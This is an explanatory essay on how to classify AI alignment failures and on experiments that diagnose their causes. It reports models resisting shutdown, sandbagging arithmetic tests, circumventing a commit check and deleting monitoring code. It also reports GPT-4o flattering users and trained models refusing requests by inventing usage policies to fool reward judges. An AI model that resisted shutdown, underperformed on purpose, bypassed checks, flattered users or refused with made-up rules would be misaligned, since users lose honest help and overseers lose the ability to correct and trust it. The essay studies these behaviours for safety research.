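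Sometimes the record needed to classify a failure is missing. Shah and colleagues discuss one such case but leave it undecided. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model may have seen few harmful requests in training and wrongly extended its habit of giving informative answers, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings were noisy, with some people preferring the harmful answer and others not.

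### Turning inner failures into outer ones

In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), John Wentworth argued that many supposed inner failures are really outer ones. If a trained policy behaves badly in use, and no other policy would have earned more reward in the training environment, then the training objective gave its highest score to a bad policy and the failure is outer. If another policy would have earned more, the training algorithm failed to find the best one. On this view, inner misalignment can cause trouble on its own only when optimisation is imperfect.

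Wentworth illustrates this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success. Contraceptive pills didn't exist in the ancestral environment, so a desire for them didn't reduce reproductive success there. He calls the use of birth control an outer failure, because success in the ancestral environment was a poor proxy for success in the modern one. Masturbation was always possible and presumably wasted some effort, so he calls it an inner failure that evolution never fully removed.

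Ngo objected that developers can never simulate every situation in training, so almost every failure after deployment would count as an outer alignment failure. He thought Wentworth was treating outer alignment as the choice of both an objective and an environment, while other researchers meant only the objective. Wentworth later added a note that the other side used "inner alignment failure" to mean any generalisation error. He found that definition reasonable but the name misleading.

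Excluding the training environment from the definition causes a different problem. Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms, asks whether the reward would produce good behaviour given unlimited data, which includes every situation that could arise. Rohin Shah would rather judge the reward on the training situations and leave the rest to inner alignment. But his version also needs a broader definition of inner alignment, as an example he gives shows. Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for walking into lava, and the training environment contains no lava. The reward causes no bad behaviour in training, and an agent that later walks into lava is following the reward faithfully. If inner alignment meant only following the reward, neither the reward nor the agent would count as misaligned.

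In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) deliberately combine the objective and the environment. They define a proxy as a loss function (a score for errors), a distribution of data and a threshold for acceptable performance. They describe a driving system trained to imitate people. A new version might predict ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better but respond much worse to rare hazards, and its average score would still improve. The fault could lie in the loss, because imitation isn't the same as safety, or in the data, because hazards are rare. They propose giving hazards a separate requirement with its own loss, data and threshold, so that better routine driving can't make up for failures on hazards.

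This is a sensible way to build a system, but a poor way to diagnose a failure when choosing between changing the reward and changing the data. Under Wentworth's original definition, too, both changes are remedies for outer misalignment. A team using his definition and a team using Ngo's could therefore run the same experiment and disagree about whether they had found a crossover.

### When the reward is a learned model

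For language models, the reward often comes from a second neural network called a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Suppose all their comparisons are sound, but none includes a confident answer with invented references. The reward model might overrate such answers, and a language model trained on its scores would then learn to produce them.

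This is an outer failure if we look at the policy, since training rewarded behaviour nobody wanted, but a generalisation failure if we look at the reward model, which generalised wrongly from correct data. It may also be proxy gaming if the error did no harm until the policy was optimised hard enough to find the answers the reward model misjudged.

The fix can also be described in two ways. If developers collect people's judgements on answers with invented references and retrain the reward model on them, they change the policy's reward and the reward model's training data. An experimenter could call this a reward-side fix or a generalisation-side fix, whichever fits the prediction. To prevent that, the label and the fix should refer to the same network. The policy is the natural choice because people want to correct its behaviour, and retraining the reward model is then a reward-side fix.

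### Arguments for and against keeping the split

Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, argues that splitting alignment into inner and outer problems turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. He criticizes a plan in which developers write an objective that captures what they want and then train an AI to care only about that objective. He thinks both steps are harder than they need to be. An AI that cares only about high scores has a reason to look for inputs that fool the grader, and he is 95% confident that any such grader can be fooled. He also thinks developers don't need to make an AI care about its training objective at all, because a loss function shapes a network the way a chisel shapes a statue, without having to resemble the result.

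If Turner is right, a reward that doesn't match what its designers want might not need fixing, because it might still produce a good policy. Developers would have to examine what kind of policy the reward produces before deciding whether to fix it.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defends the split as a way to catalogue failures when the reward depends only on what the AI visibly does. Training rewarded the AI either for doing the wrong thing or for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. In a comment on Rohin Shah's post, he concedes that the words stop being meaningful when the reward also depends on the AI's internal reasoning. He also doesn't expect each kind of failure to have its own solution. For example, tools for reading a network's internal workings might help with both.

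Another view, from a reply to Chris Leong's *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* (2024), is that the terms describe threats rather than tasks. Leong imagines a question-answering AI that kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. He suggests that the label depends on whether we think the reward should have penalised kidnapping or the training process should have prevented it. The reply argues that people can agree on the threat without agreeing to solve it directly. AI control, for example, restricts and monitors a system so that it can't do serious damage even if its goals are bad. This addresses the threat of inner misalignment without achieving inner alignment. On this view, a label can describe a failure correctly even when the best fix is unrelated to the label.

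### The GPT-4o update under six labels

On Thursday, 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

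OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

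The table compares the fix that each label suggests with the closest change OpenAI announced.

| Label | Suggested fix | Closest announced change |
|---|---|---|
| Specification failure | Rewrite the objective | Give long-term user satisfaction more weight |
| Proxy gaming | Limit optimisation | None |
| Outer misalignment | Change the reward | Give long-term user satisfaction more weight |
| Inner misalignment | Change what the system learns | Refine core training techniques, with no details |
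| Robustness failure | Harden the system | Add guardrails for honesty, with no details |
| Monitoring failure | Improve detection | Test for sycophancy, add an early trial phase, value hands-on testing more |

OpenAI's explanation best supports classifying this case as outer misalignment. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded some of the flattery directly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the more specific term "misweighting" for a reward that includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative weights. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* likewise puts sycophantic compliance in the same risk category as reward hacking.

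Specification failure and proxy gaming are harder to tell apart. If the model became more sycophantic after only a little training on the new mixture of rewards, the objective was wrong from the start, which is a specification failure. If the model improved at first and became sycophantic only after further training, the failure was proxy gaming. OpenAI's explanations don't include measurements taken during training that would show which happened.

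Inner misalignment is also possible. Users might have rewarded friendly replies in harmless conversations, and the model might have extended that friendliness to people describing reckless plans. To check this, someone would need to see how the reward signals scored replies to such people. The case for a robustness failure is weaker because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, though OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

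The case was also a monitoring failure, but that label covers only part of what went wrong before the release. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests looked good, including a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Better detection would not have helped with the decision to overrule them. OpenAI has since committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good, a change that does not follow from any of the six labels.

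Someone who called the case "outer misalignment" would have predicted the change to the reward, and someone who called it a "monitoring failure" would have predicted most of the new testing. These matches are weak evidence for the labels, because OpenAI announced the changes together and didn't report what each one achieved. Limiting optimisation might also have worked, but the company may never have considered it. The quickest remedies were a new system prompt and a return to the old model, and OpenAI could do both without knowing which kind of failure it was.

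### Whether independent raters agree

Nobody appears to have published a study measuring how often independent raters agree when they assign these six labels to the same set of cases. It is therefore unclear whether two people labeling the GPT-4o incident separately would choose the same label.

The most direct evidence is Rohin Shah's informal quiz of more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In his first scenario, an AI is rewarded during training when programmers accept its changes to a program, and the programmers judge every change correctly. Once in use, the AI forces people to spend all day accepting useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. The second scenario adds that the AI had been planning this all along and wrote useful code only to gain trust. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment. But the second scenario only adds information to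 the first, so if the second is clearly inner misalignment, the first can't be clearly outer misalignment. The researchers changed their minds quickly in discussion, and Shah is less sure they would be confused if they had time to think.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) has better data on related judgements. Three reviewers rated how valid published experiments were as measures of properties such as reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. They often agreed, but each gave a different rating on one question about strategic deception.

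Raters can agree well when they judge what a model did or wrote. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two people labelled 120 items, judging, for example, whether a text put a hack into words. They agreed on 93% of the items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the two hardest categories, however, kappa fell to 0.33 and 0.44. *Four Bridges* (2026) had three people classify deception in 24 runs of a game. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.71, a level that by convention supports only tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement came from a few cases near the boundaries of the categories.

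A high agreement rate can also hide a consistent difference between raters. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), the AI model GPT-5.5 agreed with a human annotator on 87.3% of 150 reward hacks, randomly sampled from a set of 491. But GPT-5.5 judged the reasoning deceptive in 35.4% of all 491 hacks, while the human did so in 24% of the 150.

Labels such as "outer" and "inner" are probably harder to apply than these, because they require a judgement about why the behaviour occurred. Suppose two raters each give every case one of those two labels, and only one label is correct for each case. Whenever they disagree, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 40% of cases, their average error rate is at least 20%. In the invented crossover, mislabelling 20% of each kind of failure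 halved the value of the diagnosis.

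## Finding the cause by changing one thing at a time

When definitions don't settle which label fits a failure, an experiment may help. Researchers change one feature of the situation, run the model again and see whether the bad behaviour goes away. They call the changed version a counterfactual. They can put a language model through the same episode a thousand times, which a doctor can't do with a patient's illness.

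These experiments usually test whether the model was confused about what people wanted or understood it and went against it, rather than whether the failure was outer or inner.

### Why some models resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, devised the best-known example. A model solves maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the model receives a warning that requesting the next problem will shut down the machine, leaving the task unfinished. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working, which looked like self-preservation.

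Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a test of a more mundane explanation, that the models had conflicting instructions and could not tell which took priority. The researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes in each condition. Without advance warning, the model complied with shutdown in 7% of episodes. When the user's first message said that a shutdown notice might come and that the model must accept it, compliance rose to 84%. The researchers read the model's written reasoning in the remaining episodes and found that it always mentioned finishing the task, or at least not losing completed work. So they rewrote the message to put shutdown ahead of every other instruction, and compliance reached 100%.

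They also ran two controls. In one, they kept the clear instructions but told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. In the other, they restored the original instructions but asked for shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, so that shutdown wouldn't interrupt the task. They repeated the last three conditions on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with about 500 episodes each, to check that they hadn't found wording that worked only on Gemini.

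| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied | o3 and o4-mini complied |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 7% | – |
| Advance warning | 84% | – |
| Shutdown given explicit priority | 100% | 100% |
| Explicit priority, model to be wiped and replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Original instructions, shutdown after the task | 100% | 100% |

The last row is the best evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake. A model with that drive should sometimes resist shutdown even when its work is done, and in this row no instruction told the model to put shutdown first.

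The rise from 84% to 100% can't be attributed to a single change, because the new message changed two things. Gemini had sometimes responded to the warning by taking no action, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown, so the researchers also told it to keep requesting problems. Some of the improvement may therefore come from explaining how to comply. In that case, Gemini would still have been confused, but about how to comply rather than about what took priority.

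Gemini may also have treated the whole episode as a puzzle. In 33% of the non-compliant episodes without a warning, its reasoning suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. Far fewer episodes with a warning were non-compliant, but 89% of those included this reasoning. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a voice announcing that the game will end if you take the key might be part of the game.

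### When clearer instructions were not enough

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), Palisade's own larger study, was less reassuring. It covered more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to. Clearer and stronger wording affected how often models interfered. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, which surprised the researchers.

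*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 originally resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told to allow shutdown even if its task was unfinished. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

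Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including harmless actions such as trying to submit the answers early, while Palisade counted only successful interference. So Gemini's 7% compliance doesn't mean 93% sabotage. But the stricter measure can't explain why Google DeepMind found less resistance once the instructions were clear, since any model that complies perfectly under the strict measure also does so under the looser one. The wording of the instructions is a better explanation. When the Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment, those prompts worked less well than their own. The researchers also didn't test Grok 4, so its remaining 2% doesn't contradict their result.

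BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a one-week replication that used Palisade's code and measure with clarified instructions in the style of Google DeepMind's. The model, o4-mini, interfered in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with the clarified ones. No interference in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. No interference in 1,000 runs would lower that limit to about 0.3%.

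A low rate can also have more than one meaning. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, split the rate of harmful action into two parts:

Harmful actions = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

A 5% rate of harmful actions could mean that a model always reaches a decision and chooses harm one time in twenty, or that it reaches a decision in only a tenth of runs and chooses harm in half of those. The researchers studied one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in simulated office tasks. Its low rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, and much less from refusals. A fix that lowered the rate by making the model reach a decision less often would look like an improvement in its motives.

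### Can a prompt hide a motive?

The main objection to the Google DeepMind post's conclusion came from a commenter, who argued that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, so a capable model may work this out and act on it unless it has a higher priority. Current models give a lot of weight to explicit instructions. On this view, the clarified prompt outweighed the reason to avoid shutdown but didn't remove it, and developers can't write a similar instruction for every other harmful shortcut that might help a model with its task.

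One of the researchers replied by distinguishing two kinds of self-preservation. A model might avoid shutdown because shutdown would interrupt the user's task, or because training had given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought the first was enough to explain everything they had seen. The results didn't rule out the second, but he no longer considered the shutdown episodes evidence for it. The commenter answered that he was worried about the first kind. If every session gives a model a new task, and every task gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, the model can keep avoiding shutdown without a lasting wish to survive.

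The researcher and the commenter agree about most of the data but disagree about how much control instructions give us. The researcher thinks that if a sentence in the system prompt can reliably get the model to put obedience first, the worst problems can be managed. The commenter doubts that such sentences will keep working as training on long tasks strengthens this kind of reasoning.

Palisade's position is also closer to Google DeepMind's than the headlines suggested. The title of its paper attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks, not to a will to live. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence a study needs depends on its claim. The shutdown studies firmly support the behavioural claim that some models interfere with shutdown. Gupta and colleagues think the studies do not yet distinguish self-preservation from unclear instructions or an incentive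 to finish the task.

### Model forensics

Some researchers now treat such investigations as a field of their own, which they call model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines *misalignment* as a system knowingly violating the user's intent, and a *mistake* as a system causing harm without realising it. The post gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. A model that meant to escape monitoring would get around the filter, so its developers would need stronger and more expensive measures.

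This may not be a crossover, because the expensive measures would presumably stop the confused model too, and so do at least as well as the filter on both failures. The filter is the better choice for the confused model only because it costs less. A diagnosis is still worth having, but only to avoid unnecessary expense.

*Model Incrimination* sets out a two-step procedure and applies it in six test environments. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to form hypotheses about why it acted. They then change the environment in ways that should affect the behaviour if a hypothesis is right. Nobody knows the true motive, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

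Aditya and Gerson used this procedure on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A model had to take an arithmetic test, and a file stated that if the model scored above 50%, it would lose some of its abilities and not be deployed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it was often trying to do what the developers wanted, although the low scores look like self-preservation. According to the prompt, the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often concluded that they were asking for a low score.

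The researchers removed that sentence and rewrote the file so that the consequences still applied but no longer looked like an instruction to the model. R1's sandbagging rate fell from 60.5% to 4.2%, close to the 1% measured when it had every reason to do well. For o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to zero. These edits also made the file longer and the threat less prominent, which might explain part of the drop.

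When Aditya and Gerson added only a sentence saying that the goal was to measure the model's maximum ability, R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of runs. In its reasoning, R1 sometimes repeated the new sentence and then argued for a low score anyway so that it would be deployed. This nearly misled them. It looked like misalignment by the definition above, since the model had just been told what the user wanted. They think R1 was giving the file priority over the added sentence, and the success of their fuller edits supports this. When an obvious clarification fails to change a model's behavior, the model may still be confused.

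*If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises another case, in which the evidence pointed to laziness rather than confusion. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and commit the change, but existing errors in the library blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model found a way around the check instead of fixing the errors, and its reasoning included remarks about how much work fixing them would take. If laziness was the cause, fewer errors should mean fewer workarounds, and the rate of workarounds did fall smoothly as the number of errors fell. If the model had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised someone else in the same position to leave the errors alone, but it never did.

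The investigators then looked for signs that the model knew its developers would disapprove. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would look, expecting it to choose a narrow review if it knew, and found no such pattern. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also warned that the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood it.

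The same post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations. The list shows that such explanations are common enough to check for, but the authors collected the cases for that purpose, so the list can't be used to estimate what share of alarming behaviour is benign.

### Changing twelve things separately

A single case may depend on peculiar wording, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) varied twelve features of the situation across many cases in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built eleven environments in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, setting each feature at random and independently of the others. Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to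 a system pursuing its own goals, and six were not.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| The model has a stated goal | Instructions not to act against people's wishes |
| Its goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| It faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| People will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
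| Bad behaviour would achieve its purpose | Date of the scenario |
| Its reasoning is private | Labels used to mark its reasoning |

The researchers studied changes in the rate of bad behaviour because the rate alone is weak evidence of motive. With enough work on a scenario, they might get a model to do almost anything, including resist shutdown. Comparing versions of the scenario with and without a threat shows whether the threat affects the behaviour.

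Even this comparison can mislead. At first the models hardly misbehaved, so the researchers adjusted the environments until they did. Suppose they had adjusted only the version with a threat until bad behaviour appeared, and then removed the threat. The rate of bad behaviour would probably have dropped even if the threat had no effect, because they had picked the first version partly for a lucky high result. To avoid this, the researchers tested their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

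They measured how much each group of factors improved a statistical model's predictions. Let S be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, N the improvement from the non-strategic factors alone, and T the improvement from all twelve. Then

Strategic share = [S + (T − N)] / 2T

S is what the strategic factors add when nothing else is in the model, and T − N is what they add when the other six are already there. The strategic share is the average of these two values divided by the total, T. With invented values of 60 for S, 50 for N and 100 for T, the share is 55%.

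The real share was slightly over half on average, and between 30% and 70% for most models. This share depends on which twelve factors the researchers chose, so the individual effects are more informative. A stated goal and a conflict with people's goals each multiplied the odds of bad behaviour by about 1.5. Where these two factors had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Instructions also had large effects. Whether the bad behaviour would achieve anything had little effect. This is some evidence that the models were not carefully calculating consequences, although the researchers had described this feature more subtly than the others.

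AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* treats ambiguity as a reasonable explanation if clarifying the instructions stops the behaviour, and misalignment as more likely if a conflict of goals increases it. AISI concludes that earlier alarming examples were partly signs of genuine misalignment in those situations.

One of its own environments shows why the second half of the rule needs care. Recent Claude models almost never disobeyed a request to send an urgent email about a purchase of computer chips unless their goals conflicted with the user's. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models were often asking the user for clarification before sending the email, which a sensible assistant might do when people disagree. Changing the goal conflict identified a cause of the behaviour but did not reveal the motive, even though the pattern looks like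 strategic disobedience.

### Looking inside the model instead

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether researchers could skip these experiments by reading the motive from the network's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it works. They used an automated system called CHIVE, which looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to many prompts, most of them from real users, then runs five to fifteen experiments on each case to find the cause.

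In one case, Gemma-3-27B incorrectly predicted the output of a small function that generates random numbers. The function took two inputs named "max" and "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model predicted numbers from 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error dropped from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the model to misinterpret the arithmetic.

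The researchers then asked another AI model to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. An edit counted as a change if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as no change if it moved by 15 or less. Some predictors had only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools that describe a network's activations in words or as a list of features. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two main models studied, and this was true for all three families of predictor.

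The tools gave some helpful hints, but misleading ones offset them. Their output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. One tool's output explicitly identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of their cases were simpler than the deception and rule-breaking that safety teams investigate, which might leave clearer traces inside a network. They still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. A complete CHIVE investigation costs about one or two dollars, so researchers have little reason to skip the experiment when they can reproduce the behaviour.

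### When a working fix reveals the cause

In their advice on designing test environments, Gerson and Aditya say that if clarifying a task's priorities eliminates a behaviour, unclear instructions probably caused it. This is a reasonable first guess, but a fix supports one explanation only if it would have been less likely to work if the others were true.

Suppose a model resists shutdown because it is confused about its priorities, has a strong motive to survive, or has a weak motive that gives way to a clear instruction. We start by giving each explanation a probability of one third. To use invented figures, a clear instruction might have a 90% chance of ending the resistance if the model was confused or had the weak motive, but only a 5% chance if it had the strong one. If the instruction works, the probability of the strong motive falls to about 3%, and confusion and the weak motive rise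 to about 49% each. The experiment is good evidence against a strong motive, but it doesn't help us tell confusion from a weak motive.

Broad fixes reveal even less, because blocking the harmful action, or telling a model never to do anything people would dislike, could stop bad behaviour with many different causes. A narrow edit that should matter under only one explanation is more informative, but Aditya and Gerson found that it is hard to make an edit that narrow. To test whether the pressure of being evaluated contributed to Kimi K2 Thinking's frequent cheating on a test, they presented the test as a casual game, and cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual version also made the model more likely to look for a hidden trick, so the edit had probably weakened one cause of cheating and strengthened another.

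One cause can also hide another. In a different experiment, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and discovered that the company's product was being used to monitor an ethnic minority. The model often added a warning. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden only lowered the warning rate from 65% to 59%. After the researchers had removed several other reasons to warn the investors, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. Someone who tested only the original version would have concluded that the country didn't matter.

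The shutdown experiment has a similar gap. Google DeepMind told Gemini it would be wiped and replaced, but only in the version that explicitly prioritized shutdown. Compliance there was already perfect, and the instruction could have been masking a weak self-preservation motive. A more revealing test would add the same threat to the less explicit warning, under which Gemini complied 84% of the time. Compliance should stay near 84% if confusion is the only cause, but fall if there is even a weak self-preservation motive. The researchers would also have to read the model's reasoning, because a more dramatic threat might make the episode seem more like a puzzle.

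A developer who only wants this model to shut down during this task can use the clear instruction without knowing why it works. The cause matters more when the developer has to predict what the model will do in a situation the instruction doesn't cover.

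## Specification failures and proxy gaming: rewriting the objective or limiting optimisation

If the names are a good guide to which fix is needed, developers can fix a specification failure only by rewriting the objective, but they should be able to reduce proxy gaming either by rewriting the objective or by limiting optimisation. They could stop training early, penalise the system for moving far from its starting point, or combine several reward models so that one model's errors matter less.

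This prediction is weaker than a crossover. A perfect rewrite of the objective would fix both failures, so it would do at least as well as any limit on optimisation in both rows of the four-cell test. Limiting optimisation can do better on proxy gaming only because real rewrites take a lot of work and are imperfect. A new reward model needs new human judgements and will have errors of its own, while stopping a training run early takes almost no work if the developer knows when to stop.

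Plotting true quality against the amount of optimisation should distinguish the two failures. Quality should fall from the start in a specification failure, but rise before it falls in proxy gaming.

### Measuring the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

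They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

Here π(x) is the optimised model's probability of giving answer x, and π₀(x) is the starting model's. The KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the optimised model favours answers the starting model would rarely give. The distance d is the square root of this divergence.

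The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For this method, the gain in true quality over the starting model followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

α describes how much true quality the proxy adds at first, and β describes how fast its errors offset that gain. If both are positive, quality peaks at a distance of d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak is a gain of 2.5 at d = 5. The gain is gone by d = 10, and beyond that the model is worse than when it started.

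If α is zero or negative, there is no peak to stop at:

| Distance d | Gain if α = 1 | Gain if α = 0 | Gain if α = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −12 |

These values are only illustrative. In best-of-n sampling, the distance d grows so slowly that 60,000 answers, the most Gao and colleagues tried, give a d of about 3.2. Reaching a d of 5 would take about 200 billion answers.

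The formula also shows why improving the proxy can help more than stopping optimisation at the right point. When α is 1, halving β to 0.05 doubles the peak true score from 2.5 to 5. When α is −0.2, halving β only slows the decline, and it is still best not to optimise at all. In the experiments, larger proxy models had smaller values of β, and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance.

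Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward during reinforcement learning. With the penalty, training settled at a shorter distance, but the true score at any given distance was the same as without it. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

The same pattern appears in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), fitted these methods too. Models' drift towards long answers was one suspected cause, but correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

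All this evidence is about proxy gaming. The original experiment could not produce specification failures, because it defined the gold model's scores as the truth and trained the proxies on that model's labels. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that people's labels may not match what people want.

### When the curve misleads

The two failures are harder to tell apart from the shape of the curve than their names suggest. The formula for reinforcement learning can't show an immediate fall, because −log d is very large when d is near zero, so it predicts an initial rise even when α is negative. Gao and colleagues say that the formula probably doesn't hold near the origin, which is where the two failures should differ.

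True quality can also follow more than two patterns as optimisation increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows when best-of-n sampling must eventually reduce true quality, and proposes a method for choosing how hard to optimise that did better than plain best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists the four patterns in that analysis: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by an improvement. A developer who saw only the start of the last pattern would conclude that the objective was wrong and rewrite it, when more optimisation would have helped. Steady improvement is possible even with a proxy that scores every answer wrongly, because a proxy that overrates all answers by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

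A more serious problem is that somebody has to measure true quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer systems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b supplied the true scores, and smaller models learned from it to act as judges. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others didn't. Training against those that didn't produced the familiar rise and fall, and adding a KL penalty did not improve the results.

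Models trained against the reasoning judges earned very high true scores, as measured by the gold model, but they did so with a trick. They refused the request by claiming that it broke a usage policy, made up a policy to match, and then added an assessment that called the refusal appropriate. The gold model's scores therefore did not reveal the failure. The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred one small model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

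### What is wrong with the reward

We can also predict the fix from the kind of mistake in the reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* sorts its nine hand-built proxies into three kinds. Misweighting means giving the right considerations the wrong importance, as in the GPT-4o case. An ontological error means using the wrong quantity to capture a concept, such as the average speed of traffic instead of commuting time. A scope error means measuring the right thing over too small an area, such as monitoring only highways while congestion moves to local streets.

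As the researchers made the networks larger, true reward fell in one of four misweighted cases, three of four ontological cases and the only scope case. Misweighting looks milder, but with only eight cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between misweighting and ontological errors about half the time. One misweighted reward that had seemed harmless, in an aeroplane game, went wrong when the researchers trained the agent for longer instead of enlarging its network.

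The traffic example shows how hard it is to predict the curve from the wording of a reward. Small networks rewarded for average speed learned to merge onto the highway sensibly. Larger ones found that average speed rises if the merging car stops on the ramp, because the many cars already on the highway no longer have to slow down. This is proxy gaming by the definitions above, although someone reading only the reward might call it a specification failure, since average speed is the wrong quantity. Limiting the size of the network would have worked, but the behaviour changed so abruptly that a developer watching the trend would have had little warning.

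### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen. The last column of the table gives a possible remedy for each.

| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | Picking basketball players by height alone | Use a more accurate proxy |
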